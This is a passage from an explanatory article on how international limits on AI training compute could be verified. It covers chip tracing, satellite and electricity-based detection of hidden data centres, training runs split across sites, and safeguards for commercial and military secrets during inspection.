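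Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. But it has located the buildings for only about three million chips, or 15% of the total. A government could find more, because Epoch AI relied on public sources and looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think better records could help trace many of the 4.5 million chips not yet linked to an owner, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. At the speed assumed earlier, a million H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in about three days, although a single site that held them all would draw more than a gigawatt.

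Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts (enough for roughly 10,000 H100s) by their cooling equipment. A site of that size fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large chillers or an array of cooling towers, which are rare on buildings so small. A one-megawatt site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre shipping container with no unusual cooling equipment outside.

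The 10-megawatt figure is based on a single study, in which an image classifier found every data centre in the sample above that size and missed all the smaller ones. One researcher did this with public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though they think the larger size would be difficult to hide.

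Electricity records present a similar difficulty, because smelters, refrigerated warehouses and cryptocurrency mines draw power steadily day and night, just as AI chips do. There are also many more candidates among smaller sites. One estimate is that 335 to 1,325 data centres are above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts. Suppose 20 secret sites are hidden among 20,000 buildings, and a screening method catches 90% of secret sites and wrongly flags 1% of innocent buildings. It would flag 18 secret sites and about 200 innocent ones, so inspectors would make about eleven wasted visits for each useful one.

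How much small hidden sites matter depends on the limit on training compute. A site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites find reliably, would exceed the draft treaty's limit in three days. Some proposals set the limit at 10^27 FLOP, which the same site would take almost eight years to reach. A high limit therefore makes small hidden sites much less worrying, provided that models trained below it are not dangerous. However, an agreement would have to lower its limit as training methods improve. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail first.

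### One training run in many places

An owner may also split a training run among several sites. Leading developers have legitimate reasons to do this, since no one site may have enough electricity. But the limit applies to the whole run, so someone has to add up the computation at every site, and a cloud provider sees only the part on its own machines. Ansari notes that software for recognising training becomes less accurate when the work is spread across providers.

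The results for power meters may not apply to sites joined by slower connections either. Kimpson and colleagues modelled one facility, with chips that exchange results about once a second, and linked sites may have to exchange them at different intervals. Another concern is that a hundred hidden buildings with 1,000 chips each could together do the work of a large data centre while each stays well below the size that satellites reliably find. Koopmanschap and Barten say the trend towards training over slow connections will make limits harder to enforce, but they do not analyse how well such training works or how to detect it.

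Dividing the work also gives investigators more sites to find. If each of 100 hidden sites had a 3% chance of discovery, and these chances were independent, investigators would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The chances are probably not independent, because a small team could run all the sites remotely, and whatever conceals one site may conceal the others. But people still have to deliver, power and repair 100,000 chips, so whistleblowers and purchase records may be more useful than satellites for finding many small sites.

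### Commercial and military secrets

Owners have good reasons to object to these checks. The files that make up a trained model may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, and a thief can copy them in hours. The code and data behind the model are also valuable, and customers send it confidential material. A military owner may not want a rival to learn even what times its machines are busy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that badly designed verification could expose secrets and concentrate power in the hands of those who run it.

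The network design addresses a large part of the objection, because the verifier's staff receive only hashes. An owner could also use a *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical method of showing that a declared model produced an answer without revealing the input. Such proofs also require results that repeat exactly, so Cankaya's findings help with them too.

These designs move the secrets to places that also need protection. The secure cluster would handle data from competing companies or rival states, and no two governments have yet agreed on how to build and guard one. Owners would also have to store what passes through the tap, including customers' messages to the model, for as long as the agreement requires. Some customers would see that archive as a greater threat to their privacy than the inspection.

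The detailed recordings that make a probe on a chip so good at recognising training may also reveal trade secrets. Kimpson and colleagues cite experiments in which a chip's magnetic field revealed the structure of the model it was running. A meter that takes two readings a second for a whole building reveals much less, mainly how busy the site is and when it trains. Its performance is less certain, but owners could reasonably accept it long before they accept a probe on each chip.

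Narrowing the scope of an agreement can reduce the conflict further. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, which leaves out most companies and research groups. It also suggests requiring more than one party to approve any step that interferes with an owner's chips.

Military sites are the hardest case because a government is unlikely to run classified work on a cluster that a rival helps to guard, however good the technical safeguards. It could keep such work on machines too small to fall under the agreement, or accept a power meter but no taps. With only the meter, the rival might notice training but would have little idea how much computation it used.
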